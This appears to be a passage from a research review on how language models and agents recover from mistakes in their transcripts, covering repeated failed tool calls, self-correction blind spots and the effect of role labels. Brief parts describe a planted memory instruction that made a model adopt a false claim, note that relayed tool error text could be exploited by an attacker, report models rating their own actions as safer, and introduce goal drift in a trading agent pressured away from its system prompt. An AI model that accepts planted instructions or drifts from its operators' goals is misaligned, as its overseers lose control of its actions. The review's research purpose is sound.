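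The results that show the most recovery from inserted errors may apply least to the mistakes that models make themselves. Phan and colleagues also scored unedited runs and found that at most 1.9% had wrong thinking followed by a right answer. Wrong thinking was rare in these runs, so the better measure is the share of wrong thinking that still led to a right answer. By their figures, this was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and dataset. After inserted errors, the DeepSeek models recovered silently in 41% to 78% of all cases, and Qwen3-4B in 11% to 20%.

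Natural mistakes may be harder to recover from at later positions, the reverse of the pattern for inserted mistakes. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed Qwen3-4B solutions to competition maths problems at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples shown, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. A later inserted mistake usually comes after more correct work that the model can fall back on, whereas a later cut in a solution that is already going wrong leaves more wrong work to undo.

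### Which models have researchers tested?

All the models in the four main studies have open weights, and the largest is the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that Yang and colleagues tested. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, kept at least 90% of its success after a mistake. This is encouraging for large reasoning models, but the result comes from one model from early 2025, and most of the mistakes were simple.

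In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of three newer open models, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They measured whether the models could detect the edits, not whether they recovered from a mistake. They had to leave out the strongest closed models, whose interfaces don't allow prefilled reasoning. I found no published test of a wrong reasoning step in the strongest closed models of 2026.

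The closest result concerns agents that use tools. *SecondChance* (2026) started agents from points in a run where something had already gone wrong, and counted full recovery separately from correcting the error. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did far better than the other models, but it fully recovered in at most 21% of unaided runs in any single environment. With a repair plan to follow, it corrected the error in 43% of runs and fully recovered in 27%. Agents have to repair their surroundings as well as their reasoning, so these rates don't show how often models recover from a wrong step in reasoning alone. They do show that a strong model from 2026 can correct an error and still leave some of the damage in place.

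## Why would an agent repeat a wrong tool call that is already in its transcript?

The error message that follows a failed call is evidence that the same call will fail again. But the exact wording of the call also stays in the transcript, and language models tend to copy earlier text. Gumaan points to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and raise the probability of whatever came next. A recorded failure can therefore make a repeat less likely through the error message and more likely through copying. Gumaan measured both effects in very small models and found that the copying effect was much larger.

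### Corrective gain

Suppose the shop agent gets a tool's name slightly wrong and calls `cancel_orders(4471)` instead of `cancel_order(4471)`. The shop's software replies that no such tool exists. Let $C$ be the transcript before the attempt, $a$ the failed call and $o$ the error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

where $\pi(a \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the model writes the whole call next, token for token. If $G$ is positive, recording the failure made the failed call less likely, as the harness's designer would hope. If $G$ is negative, the record made it more likely.

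To separate copying from the meaning of the error, Gumaan scored the same call in a third transcript, where the tool's reply is a neutral acknowledgement $o^{\varnothing}$ that gives no hint of success or failure:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o^{\varnothing})) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o^{\varnothing}))$$

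The two terms add up to $-G$. In an invented example, the model would write `cancel_orders(4471)` with a probability of 2% before the attempt, 30% after the neutral reply and 24% after the error message. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, this gives

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \ln\frac{0.30}{0.02} = 2.708, \qquad \Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \ln\frac{0.24}{0.30} = -0.223, \qquad G = -2.485$$

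Having the call in the transcript made it 15 times as likely. The error message then moved the model in the right direction, cutting that likelihood by a fifth, but the call was still 12 times as likely as it was at the start.

### Results on six small models

Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. All six worked in the simulated office, and three also repaired Python functions. In this part of the study, Gumaan gave the models the text of the failed call and read off the probability of each token instead of having them generate text, so there was no sampling noise.

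In the office, $G$ was negative for every model. The last two columns present the same result in a form that is easier to read. One gives the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), before and after the failure. The other shows how often, after the failure, greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, would reproduce the failed call exactly.

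| Model | $G$ | Copying term | Meaning term | Share among four candidates | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.91 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.50 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.41 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
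| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

On average, the failed call's share among the four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and exact repeats rose from 0% to 19%. The share is not the chance that the agent would repeat the call, because a model can write many things besides the four candidates. Almost all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family, and two of the six models would never have repeated a call exactly.

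The average $G$ of −17.38 nats sounds large because a specific string of roughly 15 to 20 tokens starts out with a tiny probability. It is −1.03 nats per token, which makes each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. The total for the Python functions was −73.55 nats because they are much longer, but the per-token figure was about the same. $G$ was also negative on at least 90% of the office items for every model, so a few extreme cases can't explain the average.

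Copying accounted for 83% of the effect in the office. The error message made the failed call slightly more likely there, perhaps because an error message usually has to mention the tool or the argument again. In the Python tests, the error pushed the models away from the faulty function, but only weakly. For SmolLM2-360M, the meaning term was −0.67 and the copying term was 71.02.

Copying also helps the correct call, which usually shares most of its tokens with the failed one. But the correct call gained only 4.30 nats in the office, so the gap between the two moved by about 13 nats in favour of the wrong call. Gumaan also ran a placebo in which the transcript recorded the failure of a different wrong call. The original wrong call was then 13.71 nats less likely than when the transcript recorded its own failure. Because the placebo call was very similar to the original, this difference probably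 understates how much the effect depends on the exact string.

On two of the models, changing the error message to a bare error category or to a longer explanation of the right usage had no clear effect on repeats. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python tracebacks often do, made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely. When the same call had already failed twice, a repeat was 3.33 nats more likely than after a single failure, so a loop becomes harder to break once it has started.

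### Changing the record of the failure

If the wording of a failed call is the main cause of repeats, the harness can leave it out of the transcript. Gumaan had the harness replace the failed call with a short note that gave the tool's name and the type of error but not the arguments. This removed 76% of the effect, bringing the average $G$ to about −4.1. Noting only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text, not from describing the error. Telling the model in the system prompt not to repeat failed calls left the probability of a repeat almost unchanged.

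Another remedy is to change the decoder, the software that picks each token, instead of the transcript. Whenever the model has written all but the last token of a call that already failed, the decoder sets the probability of that last token to zero. It doesn't block the first token, because the corrected call often begins the same way.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, so the mistakes were the model's own rather than injected. Each run used greedy decoding and lasted up to six steps. In the table, an exact repeat is a failed action identical to one that had already failed in the same run. A run ends in a loop if it repeats an action and uses up all its steps.

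| What the harness does | Exact repeats among failed actions | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the call but bans it in the decoder | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Uses both the description and the ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |
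| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The ban clearly reduced repetition. With so few tasks, the drops from the description alone and from the instruction could be due to chance. Neither the ban nor the description helped the agent solve more tasks. The instruction did, for reasons Gumaan couldn't identify, though the 16-point difference is only four tasks.

One run shows why less repetition didn't lead to more success. The model had converted a distance to miles and tried to save the result with a `write_file` call that the office software couldn't parse. It made the same call five times. With the ban in place, it added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument, which also failed. When a description replaced the call in the transcript, the model still wrote the original call five times, because the task and tool list that had led to the mistake were still there.

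### Why deletion backfires

Deleting the failed attempt produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the standard record. Under greedy decoding, the transcript determines the next action. If the model writes `cancel_orders(4471)` after transcript $C$ and the harness then deletes the attempt, the transcript is $C$ again, and the model writes the same call until the step limit ends the run. Gumaan concludes that the transcript must change after a failure, and that the change should not be the addition of the failed call itself.

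This conflicts with earlier advice to clear the transcript before a retry. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a task as $T$ tool calls that must all succeed. Each call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ in a clean transcript and with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ after a failed attempt, so a whole attempt succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ in the first case and $(1-\varepsilon_1)^T$ in the second. Gumaan reports that fitting this model to coding tasks gave an $\varepsilon_1$ 7.1 times as large as $\varepsilon_0$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 2% and there are ten calls, an attempt succeeds 82% of the time from a clean transcript and 22% of the time after a failed attempt. These figures favor clearing the transcript, but the calculation treats a clean retry as a new random draw, whereas under greedy decoding the model would make the same calls again.

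When a model samples its tokens at random, retrying with no record of the failure can work. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, ran coding agents on 75 real Python bugs at temperature 1, which means drawing each token from the model's unmodified probabilities. They then retried every failed attempt from the original files. With no record of the failure, the retry fixed 29.8% of gpt-5.4-mini's 181 failures and 43.5% of the larger gpt-5.4's 85. Including a shortened transcript of the failed attempt raised these rates by 9.4 and 10.6 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

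A strong pull towards repetition would probably have lowered these success rates, so the result is mildly reassuring about larger models. The agents also made better use of their retries when they had the transcript. With it, gpt-5.4-mini ended 13.8% of its retries without editing any source file, compared with 30.9% without it. However, 11 of the 71 successful retries with the transcript failed other tests in the project, compared with 3 of 54 without it. The comparison with Gumaan's setup is loose, because Ye and colleagues put the failed attempt into the prompt as a record, not into the model's own earlier turns.

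### Does the effect disappear in larger models?

Gumaan's results suggest that copying weakens as models get larger. Across the three SmolLM2 models, the copying term fell from 21.69 to 16.08 to 11.67 as size increased. The meaning term stayed between 2.2 and 2.6, so the larger models made no better use of the error message. A straight line through all six models, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

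Woo and colleagues later calculated corrective gain for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found the opposite sign. The gain averaged +0.45 nats per token in the smaller models and +0.52 in the larger ones, so recording the failure usually made the failed call less likely. In about 12% of items, recording it made the call more likely.

The two studies differ in their failed calls as well as in model size. Gumaan's were wrong and mostly improbable initially, so their probability had a lot of room to rise. Many of Woo and colleagues' failures were temporary faults, such as a dropped connection, in which the call itself was fine. A sensible call probably starts with a high probability, so copying can't raise it much. Nobody seems to have run the same failed calls on both small and large models, so it is unclear how much of the change in sign is due to size.

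Temporary faults also show that repeating a failed call is sometimes right. After one of these, five of the six models in Woo and colleagues' first study repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. When the harness removed the failed exchange and described it in a note at the end of the user's message, Qwen3-8B repeated the call every time. The same kind of change reduced repetition in Gumaan's tiny model. (The note did restate the call's arguments, so this isn't a clean test of copying.)

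This is a problem when no retry can work, for example because the agent lacks permission. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped calling the tool in 95% of such cases under the ordinary record, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed exchange, even though the note included a warning that retrying wouldn't help. Keeping the exchange and adding the note in a new user turn raised the rate to 100%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B rarely stopped after one failed call but stopped in 58 of 60 cases after three, whereas in Gumaan's models, repeated failures made another repeat more likely. A harness designer therefore can't assume that a remedy for small models is safe for large ones. Woo and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their figures may differ for agents that sample.

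Larger models do repeat tool calls in ordinary use, but the rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with size. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), agents answered questions using search and database tools, planning one call at a time. Gemini 3 Flash repeated at least one identical call in 5.5% to 45.5% of tasks, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5-mini did so in 1.0% to 39.5%. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B never exceeded 2.2%. With a search tool that returned only one result, Gemini's rate on one dataset rose to 66.9%, compared with 13.9% when it planned all the remaining steps at once and replanned only after a failure. Writing a whole new plan may make a model less likely to retry the last step unchanged.

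*SciAgentGym* (2026) examined 6,617 tool errors by models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on scientific problems. Agents scored only 35.7% on its measure of how often they avoid repeating an identical call. Weaker models were more prone to loops. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per problem and solved 23.4%, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 and solved 41.3%. These figures don't show whether the agents copied the earlier call or made it again because of the same misunderstanding.

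Evidence that frontier models copy from failed work comes from reasoning problems without tools. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with one or two incorrect draft solutions and told them to check the drafts before answering. On one set of competition problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8%. GPT-5 lost less than one point on that set and about six points on another. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks, and in a number puzzle their new answers still resembled the wrong draft in structure. The drafts came from other models, so the result concerns wrong work in the context generally, not a model's record of its own calls.

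### When the model itself is faulty

The experiments with edited transcripts all leave the model intact. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) altered the model instead of the transcript. To imitate memory errors in a graphics processor, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight for the whole run, while the agent's tools stayed fault-free. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, they counted how often an agent wrote a malformed tool call and still completed the task.

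| Model | Faulty runs with a malformed call | Completed the task anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Some agents recovered by noticing that the change they had asked for hadn't happened and issuing a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's schema, which describes the arguments the tool accepts, and rewrote the call to match. Agents never recovered when the fault made the model repeat a single token up to its output limit, because such a turn contains no action, so AgentDojo ends the run.

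These rates understate how well the agents recover, because the agents don't complete every task even without a fault. In a separate comparison, the undamaged Qwen3.6-27B completed 56% of AgentDojo tasks. If the affected tasks were of typical difficulty, its 24.4% after a malformed call is a little under half of what it might have achieved without the fault.

A live fault differs from an edited history mainly in that the damaged model must recognise and correct its own malformed call. The damaged weight is still in use at the next step, so the model may well make the same formatting error again. With an injected error, an undamaged model reads the bad call and can write a good one. As with natural errors, the experimenter can't choose the mistake or its position, but the model wrote the bad call itself, so nothing in the transcript is out of character for it. The recovery rates are useful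 for estimating how an agent copes with failing hardware, but they probably understate how often an undamaged model would recover from the same malformed call in its history.

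## Does the response change when the same mistake carries another role label?

The response often changes. In the shop example, the false statement that order 4417 is the one to cancel could appear with the same wording in the agent's own reasoning, the customer's message, a tool result or a stored note. Models object to a mistake far more readily in some of these places than in others. The reason is harder to identify because changing the role label usually changes something else too. The statement may open a new turn, appear twice instead of once, or disappear from its original place.

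### The self-correction blind spot

As a formula, the blind spot that Tsui measured in 14 open models is

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in its own turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A blind spot of 0 means the placement makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means the model never recovers in its own turn, even from errors it can fix for a user. Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.2% of altered word problems when the faulty solution came from the user and 1.9% when it appeared in the model's own turn. Its blind spot on that set is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

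The three datasets are the altered GSM8K solutions, the genuine PRM800K mistakes, and SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5"). SCLI5 has 286 questions that need no reasoning, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer attached. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Where the error is | SCLI5 | Altered GSM8K | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
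| The model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot of 64.5% by 89.3% without any training. Models differed widely. On SCLI5, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Two closed models also had blind spots, averaging 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reasoning models had almost none. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.6% of the altered word problems when the error was in its own turn and 88.9% when it was in the user's message.

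The pattern extends to ratings. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appears in their own turn than when it appears in a user's. The effect was strongest when the model had written the action itself, so tests that use fixed prefilled text can understate it.

### The new turn as a rival explanation

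Tsui's two conditions differ in more than the role label. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply. When the error is in its own turn, the model continues a solution that may already have reached its wrong answer. One PRM800K example, about seating a committee, ends by concluding that there are 7,200 ways, and the model could naturally end its turn there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role label from the position of the turn.

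*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* gives some idea of how much a new turn matters. At the points where its researchers had cut Qwen3-4B's failed solutions, they also added a short text before the model continued. When they put the text inside the same turn, the success rate stayed close to the rate with no added text, whether the text was "Wait", an instruction to solve the problem differently, or an unrelated word such as "turtle". When they closed the turn and sent the same text as a new user message, the success rate rose substantially.

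"Wait" had no effect here but a large effect in Tsui's experiment, probably because Qwen3-4B was in the middle of its reasoning and would have continued anyway, whereas many of Tsui's models would have stopped. The same difference may explain why von Recum and colleagues gained less than one point by adding "Wait" after a faulty step in a reasoning model's chain of thought.

### Training data, architecture or both?

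Tsui's explanation is that chat models' training data rarely contains examples of self-correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in the data used to turn raw models into assistants. The median count per response was zero in each of five ordinary datasets, and 30 and 170 in two sets of reasoning traces.

To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them not about mathematics. The blind spot on the three test sets fell by 76.0%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot is calculated from a ratio of two accuracies and also shrinks when the model does worse on errors in the user's message. On the altered word problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. The blind spot dropped to 35%. It would have dropped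 to 44% if accuracy on errors in the user's message had not changed, so most of the improvement is still real.

Tsui also recorded activations in two small models at the last token of the error in each placement and averaged the difference between placements. Subtracting this average difference while a model processes its own error should make its activations more like those after a user's error. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on the altered word problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random change of the same size never raised it above 2.8%. The activations therefore differ by placement in a way that affects correction, though this difference mixes role with turn position, as the original comparison does. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

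*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation based on attention rather than training data. It attributes the blind spot to how attention carries an error forward from step to step, which it describes with a product of matrices, one per step. This explanation and one based on training data could both be partly right, because training changes the attention weights and therefore the matrices. Architecture alone would not easily explain Tsui's fine-tuning result, since the model had the same architecture before and after.

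### Repeating a wrong thought under another label

Chen and colleagues removed the new-turn problem by ending every transcript with the same user message, so the model always answers in a new turn, whatever role label the mistake carries. The message asks the agent to audit its reasoning, name any wrong intermediate result and correct it.

Every transcript contains a wrong claim in the agent's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96. The baseline has nothing more. The other four versions add a second, identical copy of the claim before the audit request:

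- in a user message, after the word "Wait"
- alone in a user message
- in a tool result, as if a calculator had returned it
- in a system message, inside a tag named "memory"

The study covered nine models and three task types: arithmetic word problems, generated puzzles about ranking five things, and a multiple-choice logic set. It tested 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. It included only tasks in which the agent had already continued for two turns without correcting the claim, and it counted only explicit corrections as recoveries.

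The baseline column shows the explicit-correction rate with no second copy. The other columns show how many percentage points each kind of copy added.

| Model and task | Baseline | User message | Tool result | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, arithmetic | 30.0% | +66.7 | not applicable | +66.7 |
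| Phi-4-14B, arithmetic | 20.0% | +73.3 | +73.3 | +80.0 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, arithmetic | 53.3% | −3.3 | 0.0 | +30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 66.7% | +6.7 | 0.0 | +23.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ranking | 0.0% | +80.0 | +56.7 | +63.3 |
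| Llama-3.3-70B, ranking | 0.0% | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 66.7% | +6.7 | +16.7 | +13.3 |

In ten of the 12 combinations, the best label produced a statistically significant gain of 23 to 93 points. The two exceptions, gpt-oss-20B and the multiple-choice set, had baselines that were tied for the highest or close to it, which left less room for improvement. Nine gains remained significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for 48 comparisons.

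The memory label usually worked best for arithmetic, and a plain user message worked best for ranking puzzles. Chen and colleagues suggest that a claim is easiest to rebut in the kind of message where such claims normally appear. This explanation fits the results in the table, but they didn't test it separately.

### Is it really the role?

Chen and colleagues placed the second copy of the claim in a graded series of wrappers to separate the effect of the role from the effect of setting the claim apart. They tested each wrapper on Qwen2.5-72B's 30 arithmetic tasks.

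| Wrapper around the second copy | Explicit correction | Tasks out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% | 5 |
| Square brackets | 33.3% | 10 |
| The prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% | 11 |
| A tag named "x" | 40.0% | 12 |
| A system message with a tag named "memory" | 70.0% | 21 |

By their reading, a boundary with no role label accounts for up to 23 points, and the role tag adds another 30. But the last step in the series changes both the role and the tag name. In a further test, they kept the claim in a system message and changed only the tag. The correction rate was 63.3% for "retrieved", 53.3% for "context" and for "reference", 50.0% for "note", and 30.0% for the made-up "xqzy". A system message tagged "xqzy" did no better than square brackets. On this model, the last 30 points seem to come largely from the meaning of the word "memory", and the system role contributes little without it.

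The baseline contains the wrong claim once, while the other versions repeat it just before the audit request, so the repetition alone might draw the agent's attention to it. Chen and colleagues tested this with a control that repeats the claim at the same point but keeps it in the agent's own reasoning. Explicit correction rose only from 16.7% in the baseline to 23.3% in the control, compared with 70.0% in the memory version.

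That is good evidence against the claim that repetition or recency explains everything. But it doesn't isolate the role, contrary to what Chen and colleagues say, because the memory copy also has a boundary around it and a meaningful tag. They ran this control on only one model and one task type. The largest gain in the table, 93.3 points, came from a user message in the ranking puzzles, where they didn't run the control.

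### Naming the error and getting the right answer

The relabelled copies did not consistently improve the final answers. With no second copy, Qwen2.5-72B named the wrong claim in 16.7% of arithmetic tasks and answered 76.7% correctly. With the memory copy, it named the claim in 70.0% and answered 80.0% correctly. Llama-3.3-70B went from naming the claim in none of the tasks to naming it in 86.7%, while its correct answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. It answered the most tasks correctly, 86.7%, when the copy was labelled as a tool result, although it almost never named the claim in that condition.

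None of these changes in accuracy was significant, but 30 tasks are too few to show that relabelling is harmless. The 95% interval for Llama's drop runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7. Chen and colleagues accept that relabelling makes errors visible without improving the answers. They argue that visibility matters in itself when software has to record an error instead of silently overwriting it.

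Tsui's results looked very different because they were large differences in final accuracy. The audit request probably explains much of the gap. It gives the agent a new turn to recalculate, even in the baseline, and the agent often does so without comment.

Another result from Chen and colleagues suggests that placement can still affect final answers. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved, they planted a wrong claim and used a neutral prompt. The model adopted the claim as its answer about 83% of the time when the claim was in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it was in a user, tool or memory message. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true without checking it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%, so an external label does not reliably protect against a false claim.

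A gain of 50 points holds up despite the limitations below, but the ranking of the labels may not. The samples are so small that one task is worth 3.3 points, so the gap between "memory" and "retrieved" is two tasks. When Chen and colleagues reran the Qwen2.5-72B comparison, the baseline rose from 16.7% to 30.0% and the memory version from 70.0% to 80.0%, so the gain barely changed. But across five wordings of the audit request, the gain ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points. Qwen2.5-72B also scored all the answers, including its own. A second model agreed with its scores on 97.5% of Llama's answers but only 82.5% of Qwen's.

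### Five ways to deliver a failed tool call

An agent's mistake is often a failed tool call rather than a false statement. Woo and colleagues compared five ways of presenting such a failure to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The added text can include a *note*, which restates the call, its arguments and the error, and *guidance*, which is one sentence about what to do next. The wording of the guidance depends only on the kind of failure.

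| Form | The failed call and its error | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool's error message |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance at the end of the last remaining message if it is the user's, otherwise in a new user message |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user message |

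The right next action depends on the failure. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the same call. If the error shows which value to change, the agent should correct it and call again. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Gumaan's failed calls could never succeed, so repeating one was always a mistake. An agent that repeats every failed call would fail Gumaan's test but get a perfect score on Woo and colleagues' temporary faults.

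Repeating a call is right only when it is safe. If a payment times out, the money may already have left the account, and a second call could charge the account again. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools in the controlled tests to avoid this problem.

Because the guidance tells the model what to do, the scores for C1 to C4 measure how well a model follows advice delivered in different places, not how well it diagnoses the failure on its own. Placement made a large difference for some models. After a temporary fault, Qwen3-8B never repeated the call under C0, repeated it in 8% of cases with the guidance in the tool message (C1), and always repeated it under C2. Llama-3.1-8B already repeated it in 98% of cases under C0, so it had little room to improve.

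Moving the error can also make the results worse, as a version of C2 without the guidance sentence shows. In cases where the agent should have stopped, Qwen2.5-7B stopped every time when the error was in the tool message, but only 30% of the time when the same error was restated in the user's message. Qwen3-8B's stopping rate fell from 100% to 60%. Adding the guidance sentence brought both models back to 100%.

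### Why Llama models keep calling

Removing the failed exchange had its worst effect on Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B usually stops after a permission error under C0, almost never under C2, and always under C3.

Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently under C0, where it almost never stopped, so Woo and colleagues tested what would make it stop. With the exchange removed, stronger wording had no effect, and the model stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when directly ordered not to call any tool again. When a new user message followed the failed exchange, it stopped in 59 of 60. In the later comparison of the five forms, it stopped in 98% of cases under C3 and in none under C2 or C4. This model needed both the failed exchange, which C4 lacks, and the new message, which C0 lacks.

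C3 is the best form on average, but its lead over C2 comes almost entirely from two Llama models. C3 led C2 by 3.9 points in correct next actions across seven mostly smaller models, and by 5.3 points across six mostly larger ones. When Woo and colleagues left out Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, C3 trailed C2 by 0.1 and 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with C3 than with C2. Llama-3.1-8B also did worse with C3 after transient faults, where the correct action is to repeat the call. It did so in 82% of cases under C3 and 100% under C2.

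The results from realistic histories are mixed. Woo and colleagues planted failures at 30 points in six recorded coding sessions and tested two models on them. Qwen3.6-27B chose a correct action in 57.8% of cases with C3 and 45.6% with C2. When they stopped giving credit for responses that mixed the correct call with others, the difference shrank to 6.7 points and was no longer significant. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed no significant difference under either scoring method.

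They then built C3 into the software that serves the model, which had to detect failures by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with planted tool failures, this raised the pass rate on visible errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Kraishan's benchmark showed no measurable gain. An agent program that had the exact fault type and put the guidance in the tool message (as in C1) scored 17 to 19 points higher on ToolMaze than the automatic C3, so better information can evidently more than make up for a weaker position. C3 also copies text from a tool into a user message, which gives the text more authority, and an attacker who controls the error text could exploit that.

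### What to report about placement

These experiments vary several things often grouped together as "the role". *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) separates position, message role and written label in a related setting, testing which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Qwen 3 models were guided mainly by the order of the instructions, and gpt-oss models by which instruction was in the developer message. When the operator's instruction came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time in a real developer message, and 54% to 63% of the time when the same text had only a written label. A written label is therefore not equivalent to the real role, and the size of the difference depends on the model family.

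For a recovery score to be comparable with another, an experimenter should report:

1. The role that the mistake has in the rendered string, and any tag or heading around it, word for word. The study's own name for the condition isn't enough, as Gemma's missing tool role shows.
2. Whether the model continues an open turn or starts a new one, and every message between the mistake and the model's first new word. An audit request or a "Wait" belongs here.
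3. How many copies of the mistake the transcript contains, and whether the original is still in place.
4. For a failed call, whether the call and its error stay in the history, and where any explanation or guidance appears.
5. What counts as recovery. This includes the right next action for each kind of failure, and whether the score requires the agent to name the mistake or only to reach the right result.
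6. The success rate of each model in each placement, with the number of tasks. A ratio such as the blind spot can fall because the model got worse at correcting a user.

For the shop transcript, the report could state that the wrong `cancel_order(4417)` is a structured call in a closed assistant turn, followed by a successful result in the tool role, which Qwen3's template turns into a user message. The mistake appears once, and nothing asks the agent to check its work. The agent counts as having recovered if order 4417 is active again and order 4471 is cancelled. The score is comparable with another model's score from the same arrangement, but not with one from a transcript that ends with a request to audit the reasoning.

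## What happens when an agent inherits a flawed plan or a long faulty run?

After a single wrong `cancel_order(4417)`, an agent has one mistake to notice and one order to restore. Suppose instead that a shop's agent misreads its instructions and spends thirty turns cancelling every unshipped order before a stronger model takes over. The new model inherits a transcript with thirty examples of the mistake and the reasoning behind it, and a database with thirty orders in the wrong state. It might imitate the examples or accept the reasoning. It might also return to the right policy but fail to restore the cancelled orders.

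A failure after a long faulty run is therefore harder to explain than a failure after one wrong step. The cause could be a bad plan, a difficult clean-up, or the copying that Gumaan measured after a single failed call.

### Taking over from a drifting stock trader

Menon and colleagues studied long faulty runs in a stock-trading simulation taken from *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). The agent manages a portfolio for an invented hedge fund. Each quarter it receives new money, a list of stocks and accurate growth forecasts, and it can look up how much each company pollutes. The system prompt tells it to maximise profit and ignore emissions, but the user messages include emails from stakeholders who complain about pollution and praise the agent once it starts buying greener stocks.

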